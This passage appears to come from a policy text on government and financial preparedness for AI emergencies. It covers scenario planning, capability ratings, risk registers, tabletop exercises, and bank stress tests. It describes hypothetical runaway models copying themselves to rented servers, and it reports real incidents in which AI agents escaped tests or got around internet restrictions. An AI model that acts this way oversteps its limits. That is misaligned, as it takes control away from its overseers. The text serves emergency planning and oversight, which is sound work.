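In robust decision making, Lempert and colleagues at RAND start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas analysts usually make a prediction first and then look for the policy that suits it best.

The people involved first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a proposed policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. The planners revise the policy to deal with those conditions, weigh the cost of the revision against the failures it prevents, and run the revised policy through the model again.

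The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, had a 2005 plan that relied on pumping 75 percent more groundwater and recycling much more water. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases and counted a failure whenever the total cost was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. In most of these, rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change hurt imported supplies more than expected. The plan worked reasonably well unless all three happened together.

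The agency did not have to build everything at once. It could keep the same plan, check every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and act if it was. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do that and also to expand recycling and store more water for dry years, which brought the number down to 25, but most of the improvement came from the five-year checks.

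A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases has a 60 percent chance of failure only if all the cases are equally likely, which the method doesn't assume. The lower counts also come from RAND's own model, in which the agency always does its five-yearly check and acts on it, while real agencies sometimes postpone these steps.

AI has no equivalent of a water model that planners trust, but a ministry can follow the same steps on paper. For example, it might say the one-hour shutdown law has failed if any copy is still running a week after the escape. The table uses invented delays to show the number of days until the last copy stops. A foreign provider adds five days, and having no way to recognise the model adds four.

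| Complication | Company reports after 1 day | Company reports after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14 |
| No way to recognise the model | 5 | 18 |
| Foreign provider | 6 | 19 |
| Both | 10 | 23 |

The law fails in five of the eight futures. If the ministry adds a rule that companies must report within a day, and they obey it, the law still fails only when both complications occur together. An agreement that cuts the foreign delay from five days to one then brings that case down to six days. Without the reporting rule, the law would still fail in all four late-reporting futures even with the agreement, so the rule should come first. The next round should test what happens if a company breaks the rule.

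### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same principles to everything a government might need to do in an AI emergency. They describe each capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model or the computers it runs on. They list 65 capabilities and rate them against their library of scenarios.

Raters give their reasons before their scores. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, and then use two scales from 1 to 3:

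- **Applicable:** whether the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it doesn't, the rating stops there.
- **Deployable:** whether a competent government could use it in time without having prepared.
- **Necessary:** whether the response would fail without it because nothing else could take its place.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, where the outcome is no different from doing nothing, to 3, where the capability changes the course of the crisis.
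- **Externalities:** from 1, where the only costs are money and effort, to 3, where the harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger.

When they rate one capability, they assume that the capabilities it depends on are missing and that the ones it hands over to are working. Without the second assumption, a good shutdown power would score poorly just because nobody was assigned to restore services afterwards.

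A government then chooses a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability passes. The table applies five rules to the runaway model, with invented ratings. Shutting down the rented machines is necessary and scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for externalities. Putting one agency in charge is also necessary and scores 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities. Switching off a whole cloud region scores 3 for effectiveness, but also 3 for externalities because hospitals would lose their records. It is not necessary if the government can shut down individual machines. The scenario is a national emergency but does not threaten human survival.

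| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Shut down rented machines | Put one agency in charge | Switch off a cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, externalities of 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of 1 or 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, externalities of 1 | No | Yes | No |
| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
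| Worst case | The same, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | No | No | No |

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than usual. The rule counts only the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm, regardless of price. Spending money counts as the lowest level of externality, so a telephone hotline and a billion-dollar reserve of computers could get the same score. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the method ranks capabilities but doesn't show how to divide a budget.

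In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, because it ran out of working hours. It treats the results as tentative, and anyone who uses them should too. They suggest that governments could improvise very little, since only one of the 13 capabilities was generally available without preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where governments can already call on health agencies and cybersecurity centres.

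Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that builds only six of the 12 may be barely better prepared for those scenarios. In a scenario about winning the race to AGI, none of the capabilities was indispensable. Either the list is missing something or an emergency service can't solve that problem.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start work before settling how much risk it will accept. However, four of the five rules require the same effectiveness of 2 or more, so they were always likely to produce similar lists. Coordination helps in most emergencies, but only a little, while containment can resolve a few of them. When the rule required an effectiveness of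 3, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability.

Coordination is still a sensible first step because it is cheap. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts the government has at laboratories, cloud companies and foreign regulators.

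A complete rating would cover 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, and every rater would make up to five judgments on each. Mengesha and colleagues have tried using language models as raters, but think someone must check them against experts before relying on them. Even a complete rating would give each scenario equal weight, so adding ten cyberattacks to the library would push cyber defences up the list even if cyberattacks were no more likely. The method also assumes that the government is generally competent, which may not be true of a particular ministry.

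### Why a risk register can miss AI

Britain already compares possible emergencies in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The register plots the reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk by likelihood and harm. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios and sorts them into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent.

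This works well for floods, which have a long record. But if one expert gives a runaway model a 0.1 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, they would put it at opposite ends of the grid. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, for the 2023 register, allows for uncertainty by drawing a line through each point. A line that crosses all five bands shows the uncertainty accurately, but nobody can use it to rank the risk. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told a parliamentary inquiry that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the national assessment doesn't capture them well.

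The register also has a short horizon. The government now looks two years ahead for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years ahead for the rest. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes all emerging risks more than two years away, but that limit dates from the 2019 assessment, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee of the UK Parliament. The two-year horizon would cover a gang that attacks hospitals with AI, and the five-year horizon would presumably cover a model that escapes by accident. Under either horizon, an assessment made in 2026 would exclude an emergency that experts expect in 2033, although the ministry might need several of the years in between to pass a law and train investigators.

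Mengesha and colleagues also report a floor that excludes anything less likely than once in 100,000 years, or about a 0.005 percent chance over five years. They point out that some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above this level, so the floor would exclude few AI scenarios if officials believed those forecasts. But officials can't apply the floor until someone has estimated how likely the risk is.

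A more basic problem is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Departments have to show how AI makes other risks worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, but a model that copies itself to rented computers is a sudden emergency in its own right.

Besides using the register, Britain prepares for consequences that many risks share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI model caused the failure. In 2026 the government ran a separate assessment of all 23 of its response capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues think AI scenarios belong in that assessment. The register is most likely to mislead when an AI emergency needs a response that no other emergency needs, such as finding every copy of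 a model.

Putting a risk on the register doesn't guarantee funding either. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the Lords committee that no minister for resilience would be senior enough to make the Treasury pay for something that wasn't happening. The committee also blamed the way the Treasury discounts future benefits. At an illustrative rate of 3.5 percent a year, preventing £100 million of damage 20 years from now is worth about £50 million today. Yet the committee cited research which found that reducing disaster risk saves, on average, about four times what it costs.

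### What to buy now

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical staff, from those that assume a particular one. Waiting to see what happens to jobs, for example, assumes that powerful AI isn't close.

Different decisions should rest on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before the model goes on sale. Help for workers can depend on changes in wages and employment, as long as the government has set up the system beforehand. Support for research should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, since it takes years to train people and build computing centres.

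Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, looked for gaps in the American government's ability to handle AI emergencies. They considered a model that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed the ways officials could detect it and respond, and noted what was missing.

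In the loss-of-control story, a company's new model makes AI research ten times faster, and tests show that it may soon be able to break out. Some employees are worried about national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The government is thinking mostly about misuse and competition with China. The recommendations include regular government interviews with staff at the leading companies and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, both of which would give worried employees someone to tell. They also include an emergency unit, a clearer division of responsibility between agencies, and inspectors inside the companies, modelled on those at nuclear power stations.

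A ministry could apply RAND's distinction to the ten recommendations. Interviews, a hotline and a list of who is responsible are cheap and useful on almost any timeline. Inspectors with privileged access are harder to justify if dangerous models are 20 years away, because the companies would bear the cost and the government would have to find and keep the experts. Inspectors may still be worthwhile, but a minister who proposes them should say which timeline the proposal assumes.

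Wasil and colleagues cover only three threats, and their method doesn't show which gap to fill first. But it does produce recommendations that an official can act on, such as "staff a hotline", which is much easier to follow than "improve detection".

### If-then commitments and signposts

Some measures are too expensive to adopt now and would take too long to arrange in a crisis. An if-then commitment deals with this by tying a safeguard to a capability in advance, so nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. For example, a company might promise that if a model copies itself to outside computers in a test, the company will keep it on machines with no internet connection.

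The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies are voluntary commitments of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. According to the same paper, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on its competitors taking measures that others can verify. The paper argues that governments need the power to check and enforce these commitments, and should decide in advance who will act when a model crosses a threshold.

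In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) wants public institutions to set similar triggers for their own use of AI. A dangerous capability or a pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access, an independent review or a suspension. An automatic rule is attractive because nobody can quietly ignore it.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement has changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments.

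Their historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Governments had not promised to act if a model passed a bar exam, so their inaction doesn't show that a promise would have failed. The difficulty of choosing a threshold is a better objection. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. A tripwire at 80 percent would have gone off that year, but researchers found that GPT-4 could guess hidden answer options 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training. Officials would have had to respond without knowing how much of the score came from memorized questions.

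False alarms are a problem even with a good test. To use invented figures, suppose one in 20 new models has a dangerous capability, and a test catches it 90 percent of the time but also flags 10 percent of the harmless models. Among 20 models, the test would on average flag 0.9 dangerous ones and 1.9 harmless ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. Such a warning is enough to justify a two-week delay and more testing, but not a permanent ban.

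An automatic response should therefore be modest and temporary, and people should decide on anything more drastic after a review. This fits most of what Sarma and colleagues recommend, since they also want explicit triggers for reassessing a plan. Planners call such a trigger a signpost, an observable event named in advance that shows which scenario is becoming more likely. The first two signposts in this table are invented, and the third comes from the RAND review.

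| Signpost | Who would notice | Automatic step | Question for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers in a test | The company and a government tester | Keep the model offline for 14 days | Should every laboratory need stronger security? |
| Two cloud providers find accounts that AI systems opened with stolen identities | The providers | Send the details to one named agency | Should providers verify all new customers? |
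| AI systems automate more than half of AI research | Staff at the laboratories | None | Do plans that assume slow progress still make sense? |

A government can't observe the first or third of these from outside. It would need a legal reporting requirement or the regular interviews that Wasil and colleagues propose. "Half of AI research" is also hard to measure, and two laboratories could count it differently, so the ministry should agree on a definition before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

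The ministry also has to compare how much warning a signpost gives with how long the response takes to prepare. If a law on shutdown orders takes 18 months to pass, and the signpost would probably appear six months before the emergency, waiting for the signpost would mean getting the law a year late. The ministry should start work on the law now and use the signpost to decide when to apply it.

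## Testing plans with exercises and stress tests

A ministry may have a shutdown law, a rule that companies must report an AI escape within a day, and one agency in charge. These plans could still fail if the only official who can sign a shutdown order is on a plane. Governments use tabletop exercises to find problems like this. Banks and their regulators use stress tests instead, because they mainly want to know whether a bank would run out of money.

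### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers start with one question, such as whether the ministry could shut down every copy of a runaway model within a week. They invite the people who would make the decisions in a real emergency, or their deputies, and usually have them play themselves. A facilitator controls the timing and plays everyone who isn't there, from a foreign minister to the cloud provider's night staff. Someone else records each decision, who made it, and what information participants asked for but couldn't get.

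Players know only what someone in their role would know at that point in the scenario. The facilitator releases new information at set times, and the players have to make a decision before the scenario moves on. Without that requirement, a group of senior people can spend the session discussing the importance of coordination without deciding anything.

An exercise on the runaway model might include these four moments, all invented.

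| Time in the story | New information | Decision | What the players discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 18:00 | The company's finance department finds a bill for servers nobody ordered | Whether to tell the government | The law covers "escapes", and the company's lawyer isn't sure this is one |
| Day 1, 21:00 | Engineers confirm that the model is running on those servers | Who asks the provider to switch them off | Two agencies each expect the other to call |
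| Day 2, 09:00 | The provider asks how to recognise other copies | Whether the company shares technical details | Nobody has a secure way to send them |
| Day 4, 12:00 | A hospital keeps its records on some of the same machines | Whether to go ahead | No one in the room speaks for hospitals |

The review begins before anyone goes home, while people still remember what confused them. The organisers then set a fix for each problem, with one person responsible, a deadline and a way to check the work. For example, the head of the cyber unit could collect a 24-hour telephone number from each of the six largest providers by March, and somebody could test all six numbers at three in the morning in April. A task such as "improve communication with providers" is too vague for anyone to finish. Some months later the ministry runs the scenario again, preferably with different players, because the first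 group knows the answers.

The new information also has to be believable. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites a May 2026 finding by the testing organisation METR that the leading companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. To reflect this, a designer could have half of the agent's copies crash on their own. The players would then have to decide when the emergency is over, which is hard if nobody knows how many copies there were.

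### What AI exercises have found

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the American government's first simulation of an attack involving AI, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A CISA official said the simulated incident involved "threats we are seeing now". CISA did not disclose what the incident was, which is normal for such exercises.

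RAND has run crisis games since the Cold War. In one format, called "the day after", participants play senior officials in a future crisis, watch it get worse, and then return to the present to discuss what to do now. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' advice varied with their definition of AGI. They might have agreed more if the organisers had given them a shared definition, but that would have hidden a disagreement they would bring to a real crisis.

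Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI over several imagined years. In 2024 its facilitators reported that, across 43 games over four years, races between players were destabilising, international agreements emerged but proved fragile, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These are the facilitators' impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment, and the game's rules affect what they saw. For example, players can steal a rival's model only if the designers allow theft.

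Games are good at exposing unclear authority and missing information. A single game can show, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to call the cloud provider. That confusion is a real problem regardless of how likely a runaway model is.

Exercises can't show how likely an outcome is. Suppose eight games out of ten end in war. The designers chose the starting crisis and the available moves, and they probably left out the years in which nothing happened, so the 80 percent doesn't measure the likelihood of war in the real world. Players may also take more risks when nobody can die. Even a smooth exercise is only weak evidence that a plan works. If the facilitator assumes that the ministry can reach the foreign provider immediately, the exercise won't reveal that the ministry doesn't have the provider's phone number.

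### AI companies rehearse a public revolt

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents breaking out of an internal test, or with a criminal who finds a new use for a model already available to the public.

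The companies' planners expected the public and politicians to turn on the industry afterwards. They assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November midterm elections and would move fast to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult because many members of Congress don't understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and people have already downloaded free models that could do harm. They also expected Democrats to disagree among themselves, even with control of both houses of Congress.

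Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI's spokesperson said of the company's exercises, "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable". The company said its teams work through a range of scenarios to prepare for different circumstances. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the insiders' expectations, since a company can prepare for an event without an official view on its likelihood while some of its staff privately expect it. Anthropic declined to comment.

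Security specialists disagree about how plausible the larger scenarios are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called that idea "far-fetched". Curi describes a real case from South Korea, where one hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell it. The case is good evidence that one person can do serious damage with existing models, but much weaker evidence that such an attack could cause a national power cut.

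According to Axios, the companies' planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after the first catastrophe.

Freedom Bunker, a partisan website hostile to AI regulation, calls this regulatory capture, meaning an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. It points out that companies could face demands to stop selling dangerous capabilities while insisting that only their products can contain rogue AI. The website is a poor source, but the concern is reasonable, because legislators in an emergency have little time to compare proposals and may take whichever draft is ready. But the companies know more than anyone else about how to stop their own models, so leaving them out would probably produce a worse law.

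Publishing the drafts before an emergency would help, and some already exist. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Freedom Bunker, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security, together with two other senior officials, order developers to use that ability under specified conditions.

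A tabletop exercise would be a good test of that bill. In the runaway model scenario, the developer's switch controls the developer's own computers, but the copies of the model are on machines rented from somebody else. The players would discover this within minutes, and a critic from outside the industry could ask why the bill puts the switch with the developer. Congress could hold the exercise in public, since the bill is public.

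### How a stress test reaches a number

A financial stress test estimates how a shock would affect a bank's customers, how much the bank would lose as a result, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, and its regulator requires it to keep at least $7 billion. The bank has lent $20 billion in mortgages to office workers whose jobs AI could do. In the stress test, these workers' incomes fall permanently.

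To get from incomes to missed payments, the tester needs a formula. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses a simple one for the chance that a borrower defaults within a year:

Φ(−ln *r* / *σ*)

Here *r* is the borrower's income divided by the debt payments due, *σ* is how much that income tends to vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A borrower with an income 1.5 times the payments and a *σ* of 0.2 has a 2.1 percent chance of defaulting. If that income drops by 20 percent, *r* falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the chance of default rises to 18.1 percent.

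When borrowers default, the bank sells their homes and gets some of its money back. The table applies Chen's formula to the invented bank, ignoring its other loans and any profit it makes in the meantime.

| Fall in income | Borrowers who default | Capital left if the bank recovers 70% of each loan | Capital left if it recovers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
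| 10% | 6.7% | $9.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 20% | 18.1% | $8.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 30% | 40.3% | $7.6 billion | $6.0 billion |

The bank falls below its minimum only when incomes fall by 30 percent and house prices also collapse, so testing the two shocks separately might never reveal the problem. Losses also speed up as incomes fall, because more borrowers come close to being unable to pay.

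### The Bank of England's AI scenario

In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England described a scenario in which investors lose confidence that AI will bring the productivity and profits they expected. The American stock market falls by 45 percent over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result.

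Higher borrowing costs account for about half of that fall, or roughly 1.1 points, and share prices account for 36 percent, or roughly 0.8 points. Britain's stock market contains few AI companies, so most of the harm would come through the cost of credit.

The shock is harsher than a fall in AI shares alone. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index. If every other share held its price, AI shares would have to lose about 90 percent of their value for the index to fall by 45 percent. The scenario therefore makes most sense as a general crash that AI sets off.

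The Bank's staff compared the economic damage in this scenario with the stress tests of 2024 and 2025, which British banks had passed, and judged that those tests covered it. The Bank did not publish losses or remaining capital for individual banks. Relying on earlier tests is a sensible way to save months of work, provided that an AI crash would hurt banks in the same ways as the shocks in those tests.

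There are reasons to doubt that it would. The Bank of England itself warns that lenders may not know how exposed they are to AI, because the financing is arranged in complex and opaque ways. American and British government bond markets also kept working in the scenario, and the report acknowledges that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure.

The exposures are also growing fast, so last year's pass is weak evidence of how banks would cope with losses on loans they have not made yet. The five largest technology companies building AI data centres accounted for 3 percent of the outstanding debt of financially strong American companies at the end of 2025, but for over 15 percent of new borrowing in the early months of 2026. In December 2025 analysts expected those five to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July the forecast was over $1 trillion.

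Bank staff plan to keep monitoring whether companies can build the infrastructure, whether investors will pay for it, what AI can do, and how quickly people adopt it. They have left the effects on jobs for later work. A separate exercise, the Bank's second "system-wide exploratory scenario", examines how stress would spread through private credit and similar markets.

The European Central Bank used a different method, a reverse stress test, for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk rather than AI. The central bank specifies a loss, a fall of at least three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio, and asks each of 110 banks which events could cause it.

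Reversing the question would work well for AI scenarios, because planners wouldn't have to argue about whether a 45 percent crash is likely. The hypothetical bank above would fall to its $7 billion minimum if its borrowers lost about 26 percent of their income and the bank recovered half of each bad loan. Its managers could then ask how AI would have to change the local job market to cause that, and whether anyone would notice in advance.

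### Stating the evidence against a scenario

Chen's paper covers the jobs that the Bank of England left out. It describes an economy in which AI produces more and more while people can afford less, similar to Citrini's crisis scenario. Chen, an engineer at New York University, calls it a stress test, not a forecast, and is unusually open about what could prove it wrong.

In the central mechanism, companies save money by replacing workers with AI. The workers then spend less, other companies lose sales, and those companies replace workers too to protect their profits. A related mechanism, "Ghost GDP", is the gap between output and wages when output grows faster, so official figures look healthy while shops lose customers. In the last mechanism, AI agents compare prices and negotiate so well that consultants, travel sites and other middlemen can no longer charge much.

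Chen pairs each mechanism with one that works against it. AI also creates new work for people, and falling prices let the same wage buy more. Licensing rules and customers' trust in a human adviser protect some middlemen.

In the simulations, the economic harm depends heavily on how fast AI capability grows. If it grows by 20 percent a year and the government does nothing, American consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. If capability grows by 5 percent a year, new work offsets much of the loss and the change is gradual. In the 20 percent case, large government payments to households within six months keep workers' share of national income above 40 percent.

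Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the middle run, new work absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. Chen compares the 14 percent with the probability of a major financial crisis in a given decade. This is a mistake, like estimating the chance of war by counting the wars in a game, because the share of bad runs depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions.

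Chen reports weaknesses in the work that many researchers would have left out. In the model, owners of capital spend 15 cents of each extra dollar. Studies put the figure at 30 to 40 cents, and Chen says the lower figure makes the modeled crisis worse. Chen also finds that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit on a scale of exposure. But the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI could have had much effect. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be chance in a comparison of only 22 occupational groups.

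The paper ends with four tests. If all four results appear by 2028, Chen would consider the scenario substantially disconfirmed.

| Result by 2028 | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Wages in AI-exposed occupations grow at least as fast as the average | AI is pushing workers out or cutting their pay |
| New jobs that complement AI appear as fast as new jobs did in earlier waves of automation | New work comes too slowly to help |
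| Prices fall by more than wages, so the typical household can buy more | Households can't afford what AI produces |
| Defaults and borrowing costs do not rise in AI-exposed sectors | The damage spreads to lenders |

The wage test is too easy for the scenario to pass. Pay in the exposed occupations was lagging before 2019, so it could stay below average until 2028 even if AI had no effect. Comparing those wages with their own earlier trend would be fairer. The scenario is also rejected only if all four results occur together, so a single statistic can prevent its rejection. Chen considers the crisis under way if exposed workers' wages fall and lenders start to charge AI-exposed borrowers more, which leaves many possible outcomes that would neither confirm the scenario nor rule it out.

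The algebra has a more serious problem. Chen offers a proof that displacement becomes explosive once AI improves faster than a certain rate. In the proof as printed, the stability condition becomes easier to meet as AI replaces workers faster, which is the opposite of what Chen set out to show. An appendix contains a longer derivation, but the threshold needs checking before anyone relies on it, and readers can do this with the equations Chen published.

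### Realism, secrecy and follow-through

A tabletop exercise puts real officials into an invented situation. It can reproduce hesitation, rivalry between agencies and a lawyer's reluctance to commit, but the facilitator has to guess how long a hospital could operate without its records. A good stress test starts from real accounts, but the people in it behave only as its equations specify. The two work well together. A ministry could calculate how many days each hospital can manage without a particular cloud region, then give the players that figure on day four of the scenario.

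Secrecy is easier to defend for exercises than for stress tests. A list of everything that went wrong would be useful to an attacker, and officials are less likely to admit confusion if they expect it to be made public. But if the results are secret, the public has to take the organisers' word that the exercise was hard enough and that somebody fixed the problems. An agency could publish how many fixes it assigned and how many it finished on time without saying what they were. Central banks publish far more about their stress tests. Anyone can read the Bank of England's assumptions and object that they are too optimistic about bond markets.

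There is little public evidence of whether organizations act on what they learn from these exercises. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which drew on the Reston exercise and another held in September 2024. The playbook is a visible result, but it only describes what people should do. Nothing public shows what the AI companies changed after rehearsing a revolt.

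Real incidents offer some evidence of how quickly companies learn. Several of the 2026 break-ins by AI models, including the one at Hugging Face, came from tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, according to Freedom Bunker. The models had live internet access while their instructions described a simulation. Irregular told four AI companies in late July, and they disclosed the incidents one at a time over seven weeks. On September 20, an OpenAI research agent got around internet restrictions again to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused tool-use training and testing for its most capable models while it checked its fixes. The September failure suggests that OpenAI had fixed one flaw without looking hard enough for others. It doesn't prove that the company ignored the first lesson, because the technical cause may have been different.

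Bank regulators can make a bank hold more capital if it does badly in a stress test. Even so, some fixes are slow. In July 2026 the Bank of England was still following up its first system-wide exercise by exploring changes to the market for short-term loans against British government bonds. The organisers of a tabletop exercise rarely have such power over participants. A ministry can create some pressure to fix problems by scheduling the second exercise before it holds the first, and by telling participants that the minister will be there.

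## What alarm costs

A ministry can limit a tabletop exercise to its participants, but a published scenario also reaches people who may act on it immediately. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, a small American investment research firm called Citrini posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", about 7,000 words written as a memo from June 2028. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, described it as "a scenario, not a prediction" and expressed hope that it would leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7 percent, and shares in several companies named in the memo fell much further.

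Critics blame AI warnings for many other problems, from bad laws to models that misbehave. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

### The memo from 2028

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, worked out the story with Alap Shah, an investor. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a memo that begins with much the same loop of layoffs and lost sales that Chen later modelled, and both use the phrase "Ghost GDP". At first, companies that replace office workers with AI make record profits.

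In the memo's forecast, the damage is large because white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. These workers can't easily retrain, because AI keeps improving at the jobs they would move to. Many end up driving or making deliveries, which lowers pay for everyone already doing that work. Meanwhile, AI agents find the cheapest way to do everything, so travel sites lose their customers and card networks lose their fees of 2 to 3 percent.

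The trouble then reaches lenders. People with excellent credit records fall behind on their mortgages because their incomes have dropped permanently. Software companies default on private loans because their customers now use AI to write the software. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its peak.

Citrini called this a feedback loop "with no natural brake", which would require every dollar of lost wages to cost other workers at least another dollar. Suppose instead that workers lose $100 billion in wages, and their lower spending costs other workers half as much, $50 billion (the numbers are invented). At the same rate, the next round costs $25 billion, the one after that $12.5 billion, and the total approaches $200 billion. In general, the total is *L* / (1 − *k*), where *L* is the first loss and *k* is the share of each loss that passes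 to the next round, as long as *k* is less than 1.

### Citadel's reply

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 percent, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before, and the share of Americans using AI at work every day had stayed fairly steady. It also argued that new technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that an AI that can improve itself doesn't make companies reorganise any faster.

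Citadel Securities then argued that the cost of computing power would slow automation. Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than the world now uses. As demand rises, so does the price, until a person becomes cheaper than the machine for a given task.

The most technical objection comes from national accounts, in which total output equals total spending by consumers, companies, governments and foreigners (less imports). If measured output rises, somebody must be spending more. This is a good answer to the claim that output can grow while total demand collapses, but the extra spending need not come from consumers. If consumers spend $300 billion less and companies spend $400 billion more on data centres, GDP grows by $100 billion even as shops close.

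Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting slump would require much faster AI adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Those conditions may be necessary for a lasting slump, but an ordinary deep recession requires far less. Most Americans kept their jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009, for example. The figures on hiring and daily use also describe early 2026, and people who use AI every day in 2028 may give it much more work.

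Fortune (2026) went too far in writing that Citadel had "swiftly dismantled" the memo. Citadel had shown only that the memo's timetable was improbable and its loop incomplete. In April, Citadel's strategist Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, saw investors starting to move away from the idea that AI would displace workers and to worry instead about shortages of computing power. Chen adds that private lending already had weaknesses unrelated to AI, such as heavy borrowing and assets that are hard to value, which neither side stressed. AI would therefore be only one of several things that could set off a crisis there.

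### Three kinds of bad news

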